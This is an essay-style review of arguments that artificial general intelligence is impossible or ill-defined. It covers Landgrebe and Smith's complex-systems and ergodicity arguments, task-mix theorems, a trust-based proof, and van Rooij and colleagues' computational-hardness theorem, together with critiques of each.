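Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a separate letter to *Nature*, argued that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how minds produce intelligent behaviour, but engineers know that a language model works by predicting text, and he thought this explained its behaviour without reference to intelligence. Establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the known mechanism couldn't explain. No well-understood machine could meet that condition. By the same reasoning, a complete explanation of the brain would show that people aren't intelligent either.

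On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin made the point about mechanisms more carefully. He returned to the look-up table that Block had used against behavioural definitions, and argued that how a system came to give its answers is legitimate evidence about whether it is intelligent. In his view, language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe.

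If Maudlin is right, the *Nature* comment is wrong about intelligence, but the complexity argument is also weakened. He accepts that a machine of practical size can give generally good answers, which the complexity argument was supposed to show is impossible. None of these critics claimed that human behaviour is too complex to specify.

### A list that nobody can finish

A standard based on tasks avoids the need to describe human behaviour, but it can require too much in another way. There is no agreed list of "every task a human can do", and people keep inventing new tasks. The phrase could mean everything one person can do, or everything that anyone can do. It also leaves open how long the machine may take, what tools it may use and how often it may fail.

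The US Department of Labor's database of occupations, with roughly 19,000 task statements, is probably the closest thing to a list of what paid work involves. One statement concerns resolving customers' complaints about service or bills. That single entry covers every such complaint a customer might make, so anyone who tried to spell it out would soon face the same problem von Neumann raised about triangles.

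An examiner can sample tasks at random instead of listing them all. If a machine passes 300 randomly drawn tasks, the examiner can be about 95 per cent confident that it would fail fewer than 1 per cent of all the tasks, because a machine with a higher failure rate would pass all 300 less than one time in twenty. This works however long the full list would be, but it requires a rule for how often to draw each kind of task, such as whether complaints about bills should come up more often than complaints about noise.

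Majumdar shows how much depends on that rule. Suppose there are only two tasks, translating letters and calming angry customers. A machine scores 0.95 at the first and 0.20 at the second, and it needs an average of 0.80 to pass. If 90 per cent of its work is translation, its average is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.875, and it passes. If the same machine's work is split equally between the two tasks, its average is 0.575, and it fails.

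The proof that this happens in general is short. Take any finite list of tasks and any machine:

1. Its average score can't be lower than its score on its worst task, because an average is never below the smallest number in it.
2. If the work consists entirely of the worst task, the average equals that score.
3. So the lowest average over all possible mixes of tasks is exactly the score on the worst task.

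The proof therefore shows that a machine passes on every mix only if it passes each task, so one bad task is enough to make it fail on some mix. The same is true of people, since a surgeon who can't drive a bus would fail in a town where all the work was bus driving. Majumdar goes further than the proof in concluding that no claim to AGI can be independent of the mix. A machine that scored 0.95 and 0.85 on the two tasks would pass on any mix.

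A second theorem in the paper has a similar problem. Majumdar states that arbitrarily small changes to the mix of tasks can make a general system stop being general. But if the definition allows failure on 5 per cent of the work and the machine fails on none, the change used in the proof has to replace more than 5 per cent of the work with tasks the machine can't do. Tiny changes are enough only if the machine's failure rate is already close to the limit or the limit is tiny.

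Majumdar also argues that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program is an AGI. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that the same is true of nearly every interesting fact about what programs do. They still test individual programs successfully, because doing so doesn't require a method that works for all programs.

### What trust does in a proof about human-level reasoning

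Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the FORC 2026 conference, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define them strictly:

- An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- A trusted system is one that some group of people assume to be accurate.
- A human-level system has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

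One of their problems is to decide whether a given computer program always stops, whatever its input. Call the AI system A. The proof constructs a program, G, whose input is another program, P, together with a transcript of A examining P. G works as follows:

1. Check that the transcript is a genuine record of A examining P. If it isn't, stop.
2. If the transcript doesn't end with A answering that P always stops, stop.
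3. Otherwise, run P on this same input, and then give a different output from the one P gives.

If A is accurate, G always stops, because its first two steps are quick checks and it runs P only when A has classified P as always stopping.

But A can never answer that G always stops. If it did, there would be a transcript of it doing so. Someone could then give G that transcript, with G itself in the place of P. In step 3, G would have to run itself on that input and give a different output from its own, which is impossible. An accurate A can't answer that G fails to stop either, because that would be false. So it has to answer "don't know".

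So far, people have proved only that *if* A is accurate, G always stops, and a machine could prove the same conditional statement. But people who trust A assume that it is accurate, so they conclude that G always stops. The definitions count this conclusion as a provably correct solution. A can't give that answer, so it isn't human-level.

The human advantage in this proof therefore comes from assuming that A can be trusted, not from better reasoning. If that assumption is wrong, the people's solution may be wrong too. The argument also applies to people if their reasoning is a kind of computation. Someone could then build a version of G around an infallible mathematician, and colleagues who trusted her could answer a question that she could not, so she wouldn't be human-level by these definitions. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and they distance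 their result from older arguments by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that no machine can match the human mind.

They also stress that the result concerns the worst case, and that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Developers could train a new system to handle G, but the proof would then supply a new G for that system. They prove a similar result for systems that only have to give roughly correct probabilities, so being slightly less than perfect doesn't automatically exempt a system. But a machine that makes mistakes as often as people do, and that nobody takes to be infallible, has neither the first property nor the second, so the theorem doesn't prevent it from doing every job on Nilsson's list.

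### Humans are not fully general either

Definitions of AGI that require a machine to be able to do everything also exclude people. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, imagines a company that announces a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and the AI fails at both. The company explains that most people would fail too.

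Yampolskiy therefore separates human-level AI from AGI. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and he argues that humans don't qualify because some things can't be learned by any human. Programs can, for example, estimate someone's face from a recording of their voice, recover passwords from the sound of typing, and predict whether a person smokes from a photograph of the back of their eye.

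He also quotes an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, and neighbouring fibres mostly carry neighbouring parts of the picture. If a surgeon cut and reconnected them in a random order, no information would be lost, but LeCun is sure the brain would never learn to see as well again, even if the operation were done in infancy. The visual brain has a built-in assumption that nearby points belong together, much like the convolution built into vision networks, and it needs that assumption to learn.

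The examples support Yampolskiy's claim that human intelligence is specialised, but whether this means humans lack *general* intelligence depends on his definition. Chen and colleagues instead assumed that humans are the clearest example of general intelligence. As Yampolskiy uses the term, AGI is the same as superintelligence, so a machine could match people at everything they do without being an AGI. A proof that AGI in his sense is impossible would therefore have no bearing on whether human-level AI is possible.

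## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that human intelligence cannot be modelled, 2019 to 2026

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, have argued since 2019 that no machine will ever match human intelligence. Most definitions of AGI don't require a machine to behave like a person, but Landgrebe and Smith argue that only a machine that did so could achieve AGI, and that building one is mathematically impossible. They call their position a version of strict materialism and don't claim that the mind is more than physical. They expect narrower kinds of AI to keep improving.

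### The argument from dialogue

Their argument was at first about conversation. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, put it in four steps:

1. There can be no mathematical model of the behaviour found in human dialogue.
2. So no computer program can implement such a model.
3. A machine has to emulate human dialogue to count as an AGI.
4. So there can be no AGI.

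Some AGI researchers reject the third step. They agree that a machine that could converse like a person would be an AGI, but think a machine could be an AGI without conversing. Landgrebe and Smith answer with examples of the work an AGI would do. A robot that collects rubbish has to understand warnings and instructions, even if it only replies "Yes, master". A program that handles insurance claims has to understand the documents well enough to make no more mistakes than a human clerk. A machine whose job is talking to people has to cope with any topic, without its users having to make allowances for it.

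These are all requirements for doing a job well, so they belong to the task standard. They show that an AGI would need to understand language about as well as a competent colleague does, but not that it must talk like a person. The rubbish robot has to stop when someone shouts that there is a child behind it, but its own speech can sound mechanical.

For the first step, Landgrebe and Smith describe three obstacles. Dialogue doesn't meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model. It varies as much as human culture does, so nobody could ever collect enough to train a machine. And a record of the words leaves out much of what speakers mean. They dismiss the large collections of recorded speech that already existed because they consider interviews too stylised, and because recordings of people talking to Siri or Alexa only show how people talk to machines.

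The first obstacle depends partly on the Markov property. A process has this property if what happens next depends only on its present state. Snakes and ladders has it, because your next square depends on your present square and the dice, not on how you reached your present square. A joke in a conversation may refer to something said an hour ago, so conversation lacks the property. But a modeller can get around this by including everything said so far in the present state. Current language models do roughly that, generating each word based on the whole conversation, up to a maximum length.

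In 2019 it was fair to say that no machine came close to human conversation. Since then, hundreds of millions of people have become used to discussing whatever they like with language models. This weakens the other two obstacles, though it doesn't prove that the models converse as people do. The models learned to converse from training text that covers only a tiny part of all possible dialogue. They also work out what the words leave unsaid, such as who feared violence in Lenat's sentence about the police and the demonstrators.

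### The argument in the book

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, extended the argument from conversation to the whole mind. Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (roughly, the brain and nervous system as they produce thought) in software.
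3. Computers can only run mathematical models, so emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

The logic is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Faster computers don't affect the argument, because it concerns whether the models they would run exist.

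Landgrebe and Smith use the word "impossible" strictly. They distinguish between what today's technology can't do, what would break the laws of physics, and what mathematics rules out in advance, and they mainly mean the last. Their example is the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and they think even the general intelligence of a crow is out of reach.

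In a review of the book, Simon (2023) called its master argument original and said that it deserved philosophers' attention. The journal Cosmos + Taxis published a symposium on the book in 2024. One contributor, Ragnar Fjelland, agreed that computers will not acquire general intelligence but thought they might rule the world anyway. In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) left the core argument unchanged, applied it to large language models and added a chapter on the limits of physics. The publisher quotes the philosopher Robert Hanna, who finds the new edition "absolutely convincing", but there seems to be no independent review of it so far.

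### What makes a system complex

In everyday speech a jet engine is complex. Landgrebe and Smith would call it complicated, and they reserve "complex" for systems with certain physical properties. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, list six of these, to which they add the lack of ergodicity:

- **Evolutionary character:** the system develops new kinds of parts and new ways for them to interact.
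- **Dependent interactions:** what one part does depends on what others are doing.
- **Force overlay:** several physical forces act on the parts at once.
- **Non-equilibrium dynamics:** energy keeps flowing through the system, so it never settles down.
- **Context dependence:** the system behaves by different principles in different surroundings.
- **No stable phase space:** the list of quantities needed to describe the system changes over time.

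Landgrebe and Smith (2021) argue in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* that a model works only for the quantities it was built with, so a new quantity can suddenly make it badly wrong. A swinging pendulum's angle and speed describe it completely, and they will still do so next year. But a child who learns to swim or to play tag begins to behave in ways that last year's list of quantities could not describe.

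Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as missiles, cars and the solar system viewed as a set of bodies attracting one another. They count all the devices that engineers build, including neural networks, as logic systems in their main functions. But they also say that a steam engine is a logic system when we consider how it drives a train, and a complex system when we consider how energy dissipates in its boiler. A driver can control the train's speed through the boiler pressure without modelling how the steam swirls.

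If one object can be complex in some respects and easy to model in others, as in this example, showing that the brain is a complex system isn't enough. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the aspects of it that matter for intelligence are as hard to model as the steam. They say that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system, and point out that intoxication or disease in part of the brain can ruin its performance. But damage to the boiler would also ruin the engine's performance, and engineers can still model the train's speed.

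A model can also imitate a system without predicting it accurately. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of weather forecasts, which become less accurate over time because the effects that a model leaves out grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, a temperature that is wrong by a thousandth of a degree today will be wrong by about one degree in twenty days, so nobody can predict whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular afternoon next March. But the same kind of model can still generate believable weather for that month. A machine that only has to pass for a person needs to produce believable behaviour in the same way, as with Turing's plausible values of pi.

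### Average players and typical players

Ergodicity has become central to the argument. A process is ergodic if the average over one very long run equals the average over all possible runs. In symbols, for a quantity X that changes over time,

(1/T) × (the sum of X from time 0 to time T) → E[X] as T grows,

where E[X] is the average over all possible runs. Rolling a die is ergodic. If 6,000 people roll a die once each, their average will be close to 3.5, and so will the average of one person who rolls it 6,000 times.

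Now take a gamble that Landgrebe and Smith borrow from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05,

so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a single player who keeps playing will win about half the rounds and lose about half. One win and one loss multiply the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which over two rounds is the same as multiplying it by √0.9, or about 0.949, each time. That player loses about 5 per cent a round.

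Two rounds are enough to show that both figures are correct. A player who starts with £100 is equally likely to get win-win, win-loss, loss-win or loss-loss, and ends with £225, £90, £90 or £36. The average is £110.25, which is £100 with two rises of 5 per cent, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is around £13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence. A few enormous winners pull the average up, and only about 14 per cent of players are ahead at all.

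So someone who looked only at the crowd's average would badly misjudge their own outcome. Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning involves a comparable mistake about human behaviour.

### From the gamble to training data

A learning program minimises its average error on a set of examples. If a spam filter misclassifies 20 of 1,000 test emails, its measured error rate is 2 per cent. If future emails come from the same distribution as the test emails, the true error rate is probably between about 1 and 3 per cent. That estimate no longer holds when spammers change their methods, because the new emails come from a different distribution.

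Landgrebe and Smith argue that the condition never holds for human behaviour. People and their surroundings are complex systems and therefore non-ergodic, they say, so the situations a machine encounters in use will always come from a different distribution than its training data. In an earlier version of the argument, they wrote that records of such processes are never representative, because there is no fixed distribution to sample from. They gave the example of children in a school playground, whose patterns of play can change at any moment for any number of reasons.

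Landgrebe and Smith are right that conditions change and that a good test score is weak evidence of how well a system will cope with those changes. But ergodicity is the wrong property for showing this.

First, a non-ergodic process, such as the gamble, can be easy to learn. Anyone who records a few hundred rounds will see that each round multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 about equally often, and can work out that average wealth grows while the typical player's wealth shrinks. Or suppose each player receives one of two bent coins to keep. One lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The average over all players is 50 per cent heads, but no single player's tosses average 50 per cent in the long run, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet ten tosses will almost always show which coin a player has, and an observer can then predict nine tosses in ten.

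Even an ergodic process can produce misleading data. Temperatures that repeat the same cycle every year have the same long-run average whenever the record begins, but a program trained only on June temperatures will predict January's badly.

Landgrebe and Smith partly anticipate this. They warn that the gamble "does not generalise to real complex systems", because real ones lack the recurrent patterns that make the gamble simple. That may be so, but then their argument depends entirely on the absence of such patterns, and calling a process non-ergodic doesn't show that they are absent. The playground has many recurrent patterns. A teacher can't say who will be chasing whom in five minutes, but knows that a child who falls will cry and that most of the children will go back inside when the bell rings.

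Landgrebe and Smith make a second leap, from having no guarantee of success to being certain of failure. A rule learned in one set of situations may work in others. Someone who learned to add with small numbers can add large ones that never came up in the lessons. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on token sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false. Miller estimates that there are 10^30 or so twenty-word sentences, and 32 trillion tokens of training material can contain fewer than one in 30 quadrillion of them. People don't pick their sentences at random, but a long request with its own names and details is nearly always new, and language models routinely answer such requests.

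Landgrebe and Smith may instead mean that machines will fail in new *kinds* of situation. That claim is more reasonable, and machines often do fail this way. But how new a situation has to be before a machine fails varies between models and has to be measured, so a definition of ergodicity can't settle it.

People have the same problem, since their experience also comes from a past that differs from the future. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is. If they are right, something made of ordinary matter can cope with a non-ergodic world. Their argument against machines must then depend on the claim that nobody can model what the brain does.

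### Universal approximation

The most common mathematical reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that neural networks can represent practically anything. It relies on theorems from 1989 by George Cybenko and by Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. In the later, more general version, a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs as closely as you like. The units can have any response that is not a polynomial.

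The function x² between 0 and 1 shows how this works. Five units each output zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line. Their thresholds are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The first unit adds a slope of 0.2, and each of the others adds another 0.4. Their sum is a line with four bends that touches the curve at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, and is never more than 0.01 away from it. With 50 units, the largest error falls to 0.0001. Units whose output was, for example, a cubic polynomial could not do this for every curve, because a sum of cubics is only another cubic, however many there are.

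The universal approximation theorem implies that if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some neural network can represent it as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem but argue that it has three limits. It guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. It covers only a fixed range of inputs, while new ones keep arising in the world. It also assumes there is a stable function to approximate, and they deny that complex systems have one.

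The first point is correct and is enough to defeat the reply. Block's conversation table also exists in this sense, and nobody can build that either. The other two points are weaker. Much of the apparent instability disappears if the input includes enough of the situation. The right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes over time, but it is fixed once the input includes the date and that day's news. New slang is still a string of letters, which a program can receive like any other. A network has no information about an election held after its training unless somebody supplies the result or it looks the result up, but the same is true of a person who has been away at sea.

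### Simulating a brain from the laws of physics

Another reply starts from physics. The Church-Turing thesis, from the 1930s, is that a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) can calculate anything an idealised person could by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a much stronger principle about nature, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Ordinary computers can't simulate quantum systems exactly, so he described a universal quantum computer that could.

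The argument against Landgrebe and Smith is then short:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. It obeys physical laws. In quantum mechanics, the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) turns the state of an isolated system now into its state after a time t. H describes the system's energy and how its parts interact, and ħ is a constant of nature.
3. By Deutsch's principle, a quantum computer can simulate this process as precisely as required. So nothing in principle prevents a computer from doing what a brain does.

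Landgrebe and Smith point out that Deutsch's principle is an unproved conjecture. More importantly, the simulation needs H and the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, as well as a description of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy. Nobody is going to build an AGI this way, because nobody could measure all this. Writing it down would be no easier, since an ordinary computer may need 2^300 numbers, about 2 × 10^90, to record the quantum state of just 300 particles that have two possible states each.

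Landgrebe and Smith's last answer is that even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system and could not forecast an open environment. But the simulation doesn't need to forecast one to match human intelligence, because each human also follows only one path and can't forecast an open environment either. A simulated brain that received the same signals as a real one would react to events as they happened, just as the real brain would, and that would be human-level intelligence by any definition.

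In answering the physical argument, Landgrebe and Smith write that they do not claim a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its equations and starting state are known, only that nobody can obtain these, which they call "in-practice unobtainability". This is much weaker than the book's claim, which put AGI in the same class as solving the halting problem, because no amount of extra information would make the halting problem solvable.

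### Rapaport's reply

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher who worked at Smith's university, had already made this point against the first edition. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), he distinguishes two senses of the claim that complex systems cannot be modelled. The "Epistemic Cannot" means that no currently known mathematics can model them, and the "Logical Cannot" means that no mathematics ever could. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith need the second, but that their evidence supports only the first.

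The book contains no proof about complex systems comparable to the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, which assumes that a suitable program exists and derives a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith instead review existing methods, explain why each falls short, and say that a better one would need a discovery even more far-reaching than calculus. They add that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never come. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said much the same about calculus. In their 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith accepted that suitable methods might be developed one day if mathematics and physics were fundamentally transformed.

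He also notices that the book comes close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model reliably enough for use in technology. That definition makes it trivially true that complex systems can't be modelled, but nobody can then call the brain complex without first showing that it can't be modelled, which is the point in dispute. The textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on most, by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, describes complex systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the view that they are incomprehensible.

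Rapaport next objects that human-level AI does not have to copy the brain. He distinguishes simulating a behaviour (producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method) from emulating it (producing them in the same way, perhaps down to the internal steps), and he thinks most AI researchers want only to simulate. There is also no standard brain to copy, because human abilities cover a range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. He compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to proving that no ladder can reach the moon, which is true but doesn't rule out a rocket.

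The machine also doesn't need a perfect model. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. Rapaport adds that every model, including those in people's heads, has to leave things out to be useful. For example, someone who tried to take in every detail of a street would never cross it.

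Rapaport's case is a strong reply to a claim of mathematical impossibility, but it doesn't show that anyone will find another route. In 2024 he suggested combining machine learning with hand-written common sense, because he thought language models only appeared to reason and plan. A practical obstacle can last for ever, but a claim about what engineers can manage in practice is open to evidence from what they build.

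### If the machine only has to do the work

In the book, Landgrebe and Smith count a machine as an AGI if its intelligence equals or exceeds that of human beings, or if it can cope with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do. The second condition concerns task performance, so a machine could meet it without emulating the human neurocognitive system, and the premise that an AGI must do so fails. Even if the brain is a complex system that nobody will ever model, it doesn't follow that AGI in this sense is impossible, just as the difficulty of modelling a grandmaster's brain didn't imply that chess programs would lose.

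Landgrebe and Smith don't think chess is a fair comparison, because its rules are fixed and its world is tiny. They also reject the best-known definitions of intelligence that don't refer to human beings. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, for example, define intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Landgrebe and Smith object that a one-millimetre worm with 302 neurons would count as intelligent under this definition, because it can reproduce in a compost heap.

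Landgrebe and Smith object to Hutter's formula, which adds up an agent's rewards over many environments. They say a fixed description of an environment can't represent a predator watching its prey and following it from place to place. This seems to be a misreading, because the description is a set of rules, and fixed rules can produce a scene that changes with what the agent does, as the rules of chess do. Their more serious objection is that rewards in nature come too erratically for any such rules to generate. But this repeats their claim about complex systems, so it can't independently support that claim.

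Landgrebe and Smith prefer a definition from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who aimed to build machines that move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to maintain their "life and reproduction". The worm would pass this test too, but here Landgrebe and Smith use the definition as a minimum. They argue that if engineers can't build something as intelligent as an ant, they certainly can't build something as intelligent as a person.

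This doesn't follow by the task standard. It assumes that machines must match an ant's abilities before they can match a human's, but they have not developed in that order. A language model can translate a contract but can't forage or defend a nest. Whether an AGI has to be able to do what ants do depends on whether the definition includes physical work. Gubrud's definition did, while the one from Morris and colleagues does not.

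Part of the argument still applies under the changed standard, because even a machine that is nothing like a brain has to work in an environment full of complex systems, including people. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a self-driving car in dense traffic in downtown San Francisco, where a flock of birds may fly low across the road just as a child runs after a ball. They say that nobody can collect adequate training data for such a setting. Yet Waymo has run a driverless taxi service there, open to the public, since 2024. Its cars are a long way from general intelligence, since they keep to areas Waymo has mapped in detail and can request advice from remote staff in unclear situations. But they do cope with streets full of complex systems, using incomplete and inexact models.

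## Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem on learning human behaviour, 2023 to 2026

Landgrebe and Smith's case depends on the claim that nobody can obtain a mathematical model of the human mind. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a program for human behaviour exists, but claim to prove that no method of learning from data can find it in a practical amount of time.

A preprint by van Rooij and colleagues was circulating by August 2023, and the journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* published the paper in September 2024. The paper disputes AI companies' claim that AGI is inevitable and near, and it criticises some cognitive scientists for treating AI systems as models of the mind.

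### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof starts from a thought experiment about a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a machine that behaves like a human. Ingenia can keep drawing situation-behaviour pairs from a distribution D, which captures what people might do in each situation, and can use any method to turn these samples into a program. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. In its formal version, Ingenia receives a whole number K and a way of sampling from D. The task is to find a program of length at most K, for an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

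Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The terms have these meanings:

- n is the number of binary digits that describe a situation.
- s is a situation drawn at random from D, and A(s) is what the algorithm does in it.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a human might show in situation s.
- |B_s| / |B| is the share of behaviours that are acceptable, and so the success rate of a machine that picks at random.
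- ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat chance.
- δ(n) is the probability that Ingenia's samples lead to a program that good.

The margin and the probability must both be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/n^d for some fixed power d once n is large enough.

Suppose there are two behaviours, such as saying yes or no, and one of them is acceptable in each situation. A random choice is then acceptable half the time, so chance is 1/2. If n is 100, and ε and δ are both 1/n, the program has to behave acceptably 51 per cent of the time, and Ingenia has to find such a program in only one attempt out of a hundred. If ε is 1/n², 50.01 per cent is enough. With 1,024 behaviours, eight of them acceptable, chance is about 0.8 per cent, and an ε of 1/100 raises the target to about 1.8 per cent.

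Van Rooij and colleagues also make the task easier than an engineer's real job in other ways:

- The samples are random, unbiased and free of errors. Real engineers collect text from the internet, often without knowing who produced it or in what situation.
- Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that meets the target is certain to exist.
- K can be as large as the memory that Ingenia can buy.

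They argue that if the task is infeasible even on these terms, building human-like AI from real data must be at least as hard.

### Perfect or no better than chance

To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which they admit is "somewhat unnatural" and has no special connection to human thought. The solver can draw examples, each consisting of a string of n binary digits and a label, 0 or 1. The solver also gets a number k and a promise that one of two things is true:

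- **Perfect:** some efficient program of length at most k gives the right label every time.
- **Chance:** no program of length at most k, however slow, is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The solver has to determine which case it has been given. If n is 100 and c is 1/2, the extra term is 1/2^10, so in the Chance case the best program is right at most about 50.1 per cent of the time. If n is 10,000, the extra term is less than 1/10^30.

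Someone who had the right program could easily tell 100 per cent from 50 per cent by trying it on a few dozen examples. Without it, they would have to search roughly 2^k programs, and failing to find a good one doesn't show that none exists. An observer of Turing's Manchester program would have the same difficulty.

In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that the puzzle is hard. The question of whether learning efficient programs is NP-hard had been open since about 1990, when Ker-I Ko showed that a class of standard proof techniques could not settle it. Hirahara used a technique outside that class.

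### How the proof works

Suppose someone had a fast method, M, for AI-by-Learning. With n at 100, and ε and δ both at 1/100, they could solve Perfect-vs-Chance like this:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, set K equal to k, and run M on the examples.
2. Test the program that M returns on a million new examples.
3. Do this 500 times and keep the program with the best score.
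4. If its score is above 50.5 per cent, answer "Perfect". Otherwise, answer "Chance".

In the Perfect case, each run has at least a 1 per cent chance of producing a program that is right at least 51 per cent of the time, so the probability that all 500 runs fail is at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. In the Chance case, no program that M is allowed to return can be right more than about 50.1 per cent of the time. Random variation in a test of a million examples is around 0.05 percentage points, so such a program is extremely unlikely to score above 50.5 per cent.

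The procedure therefore answers correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. The number of runs and tests grows only polynomially with n, so if M is fast, the procedure is fast and would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M can't exist and call this the Ingenia Theorem.

The theorem is conditional. Hirahara's proof and the procedure above both use random choices, so the contradiction needs the assumption that even randomised methods, which may occasionally be wrong, can't solve every NP problem quickly (written NP ⊄ BPP). This is slightly stronger than the better-known assumption that P ≠ NP. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) describes both as widely believed but unproven, and few people would reject the theorem for relying on NP ⊄ BPP.

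The limit on the program's length matters more. In the Chance case, a program longer than k might still get every label right, so a method that returned longer programs could pass the test in step 4 and give the wrong answer to the puzzle. The proof therefore doesn't show that learning stays hard when K is far larger than the shortest program that works, and an engineer with plenty of spare memory may have an easier problem. Some patterns, such as those made by cryptographic functions, seem hard to learn however long the program is allowed to be, but this depends on stronger assumptions than NP ⊄ BPP.

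### Decoys, deadlines and parts of a mind

Van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. But a theorem of this kind can't show what will be feasible by a given date, because it describes how the computing time for the hardest cases grows as n increases, without giving the time needed at any particular n. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of points is also NP-hard, yet by 2006 mathematicians had found a trip through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest.

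They are more convincing when they criticise claims that AGI is inevitable. Anyone who says a search is bound to succeed in practice needs a reason to think it will finish in a realistic time, and improving test scores don't provide one. Still, it is much harder to show that AGI won't be achieved than to show that it isn't guaranteed.

Van Rooij and colleagues also need to explain why existing systems often seem human. Engineers produce these systems either with fast methods or by stopping slow ones early. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that, since no fast method solves AI-by-Learning, these systems must fail to capture human behaviour even approximately. They call the systems "decoys" and predict that people will repeatedly claim a system is human-like, and that a stricter test will then refute each claim.

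This inference has a gap, because a problem that is intractable in the worst case may still be easy in the case the engineer cares about. The claim that a system will be "wrong in exponentially many situations" is also less damaging than it sounds. If 1,000 binary digits describe a situation, there are about 10^301 situations. A system wrong in one situation out of every million would be wrong in about 10^295 of them and right in the other 99.9999 per cent.

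The prediction about stricter tests is also difficult to refute, because van Rooij and colleagues hold that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. By that rule, no system can pass, because any test it passed would count as not critical enough. The formal target is much easier to check, because it only requires the system to beat chance.

They then argue against building a mind in pieces. If engineers could quickly make approximate models of memory, language and planning, and quickly join them, they would have a fast method for modelling all of cognition, which the theorem rules out. So at least one of the two steps must be slow. Van Rooij and colleagues add that language or reasoning alone is as open-ended as the whole mind, so modelling just one of them would be difficult for the same reason. The reasoning about joining the parts is valid, but it only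 applies to human minds if the theorem does.

### Two meanings of D

Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches at the University of Toronto, argues that the theorem does not apply to human minds, because D stands for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D is whatever distribution comes from the puzzle, and the only condition is that a computer can sample from it efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour well might learn nothing from the puzzle's strings and labels. In that case, step 1 of the procedure fails and the proof does not reach a contradiction.

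As Guerzhoy points out, the paper's appendix avoids this by requiring a method that works "regardless of the distribution". He accepts that the proof can succeed with that requirement. But AI-by-Learning then becomes the problem of learning any pattern from examples. Researchers have known since the 1980s that some easily computed patterns are infeasible to learn, so the result is correct but not specific to human behaviour.

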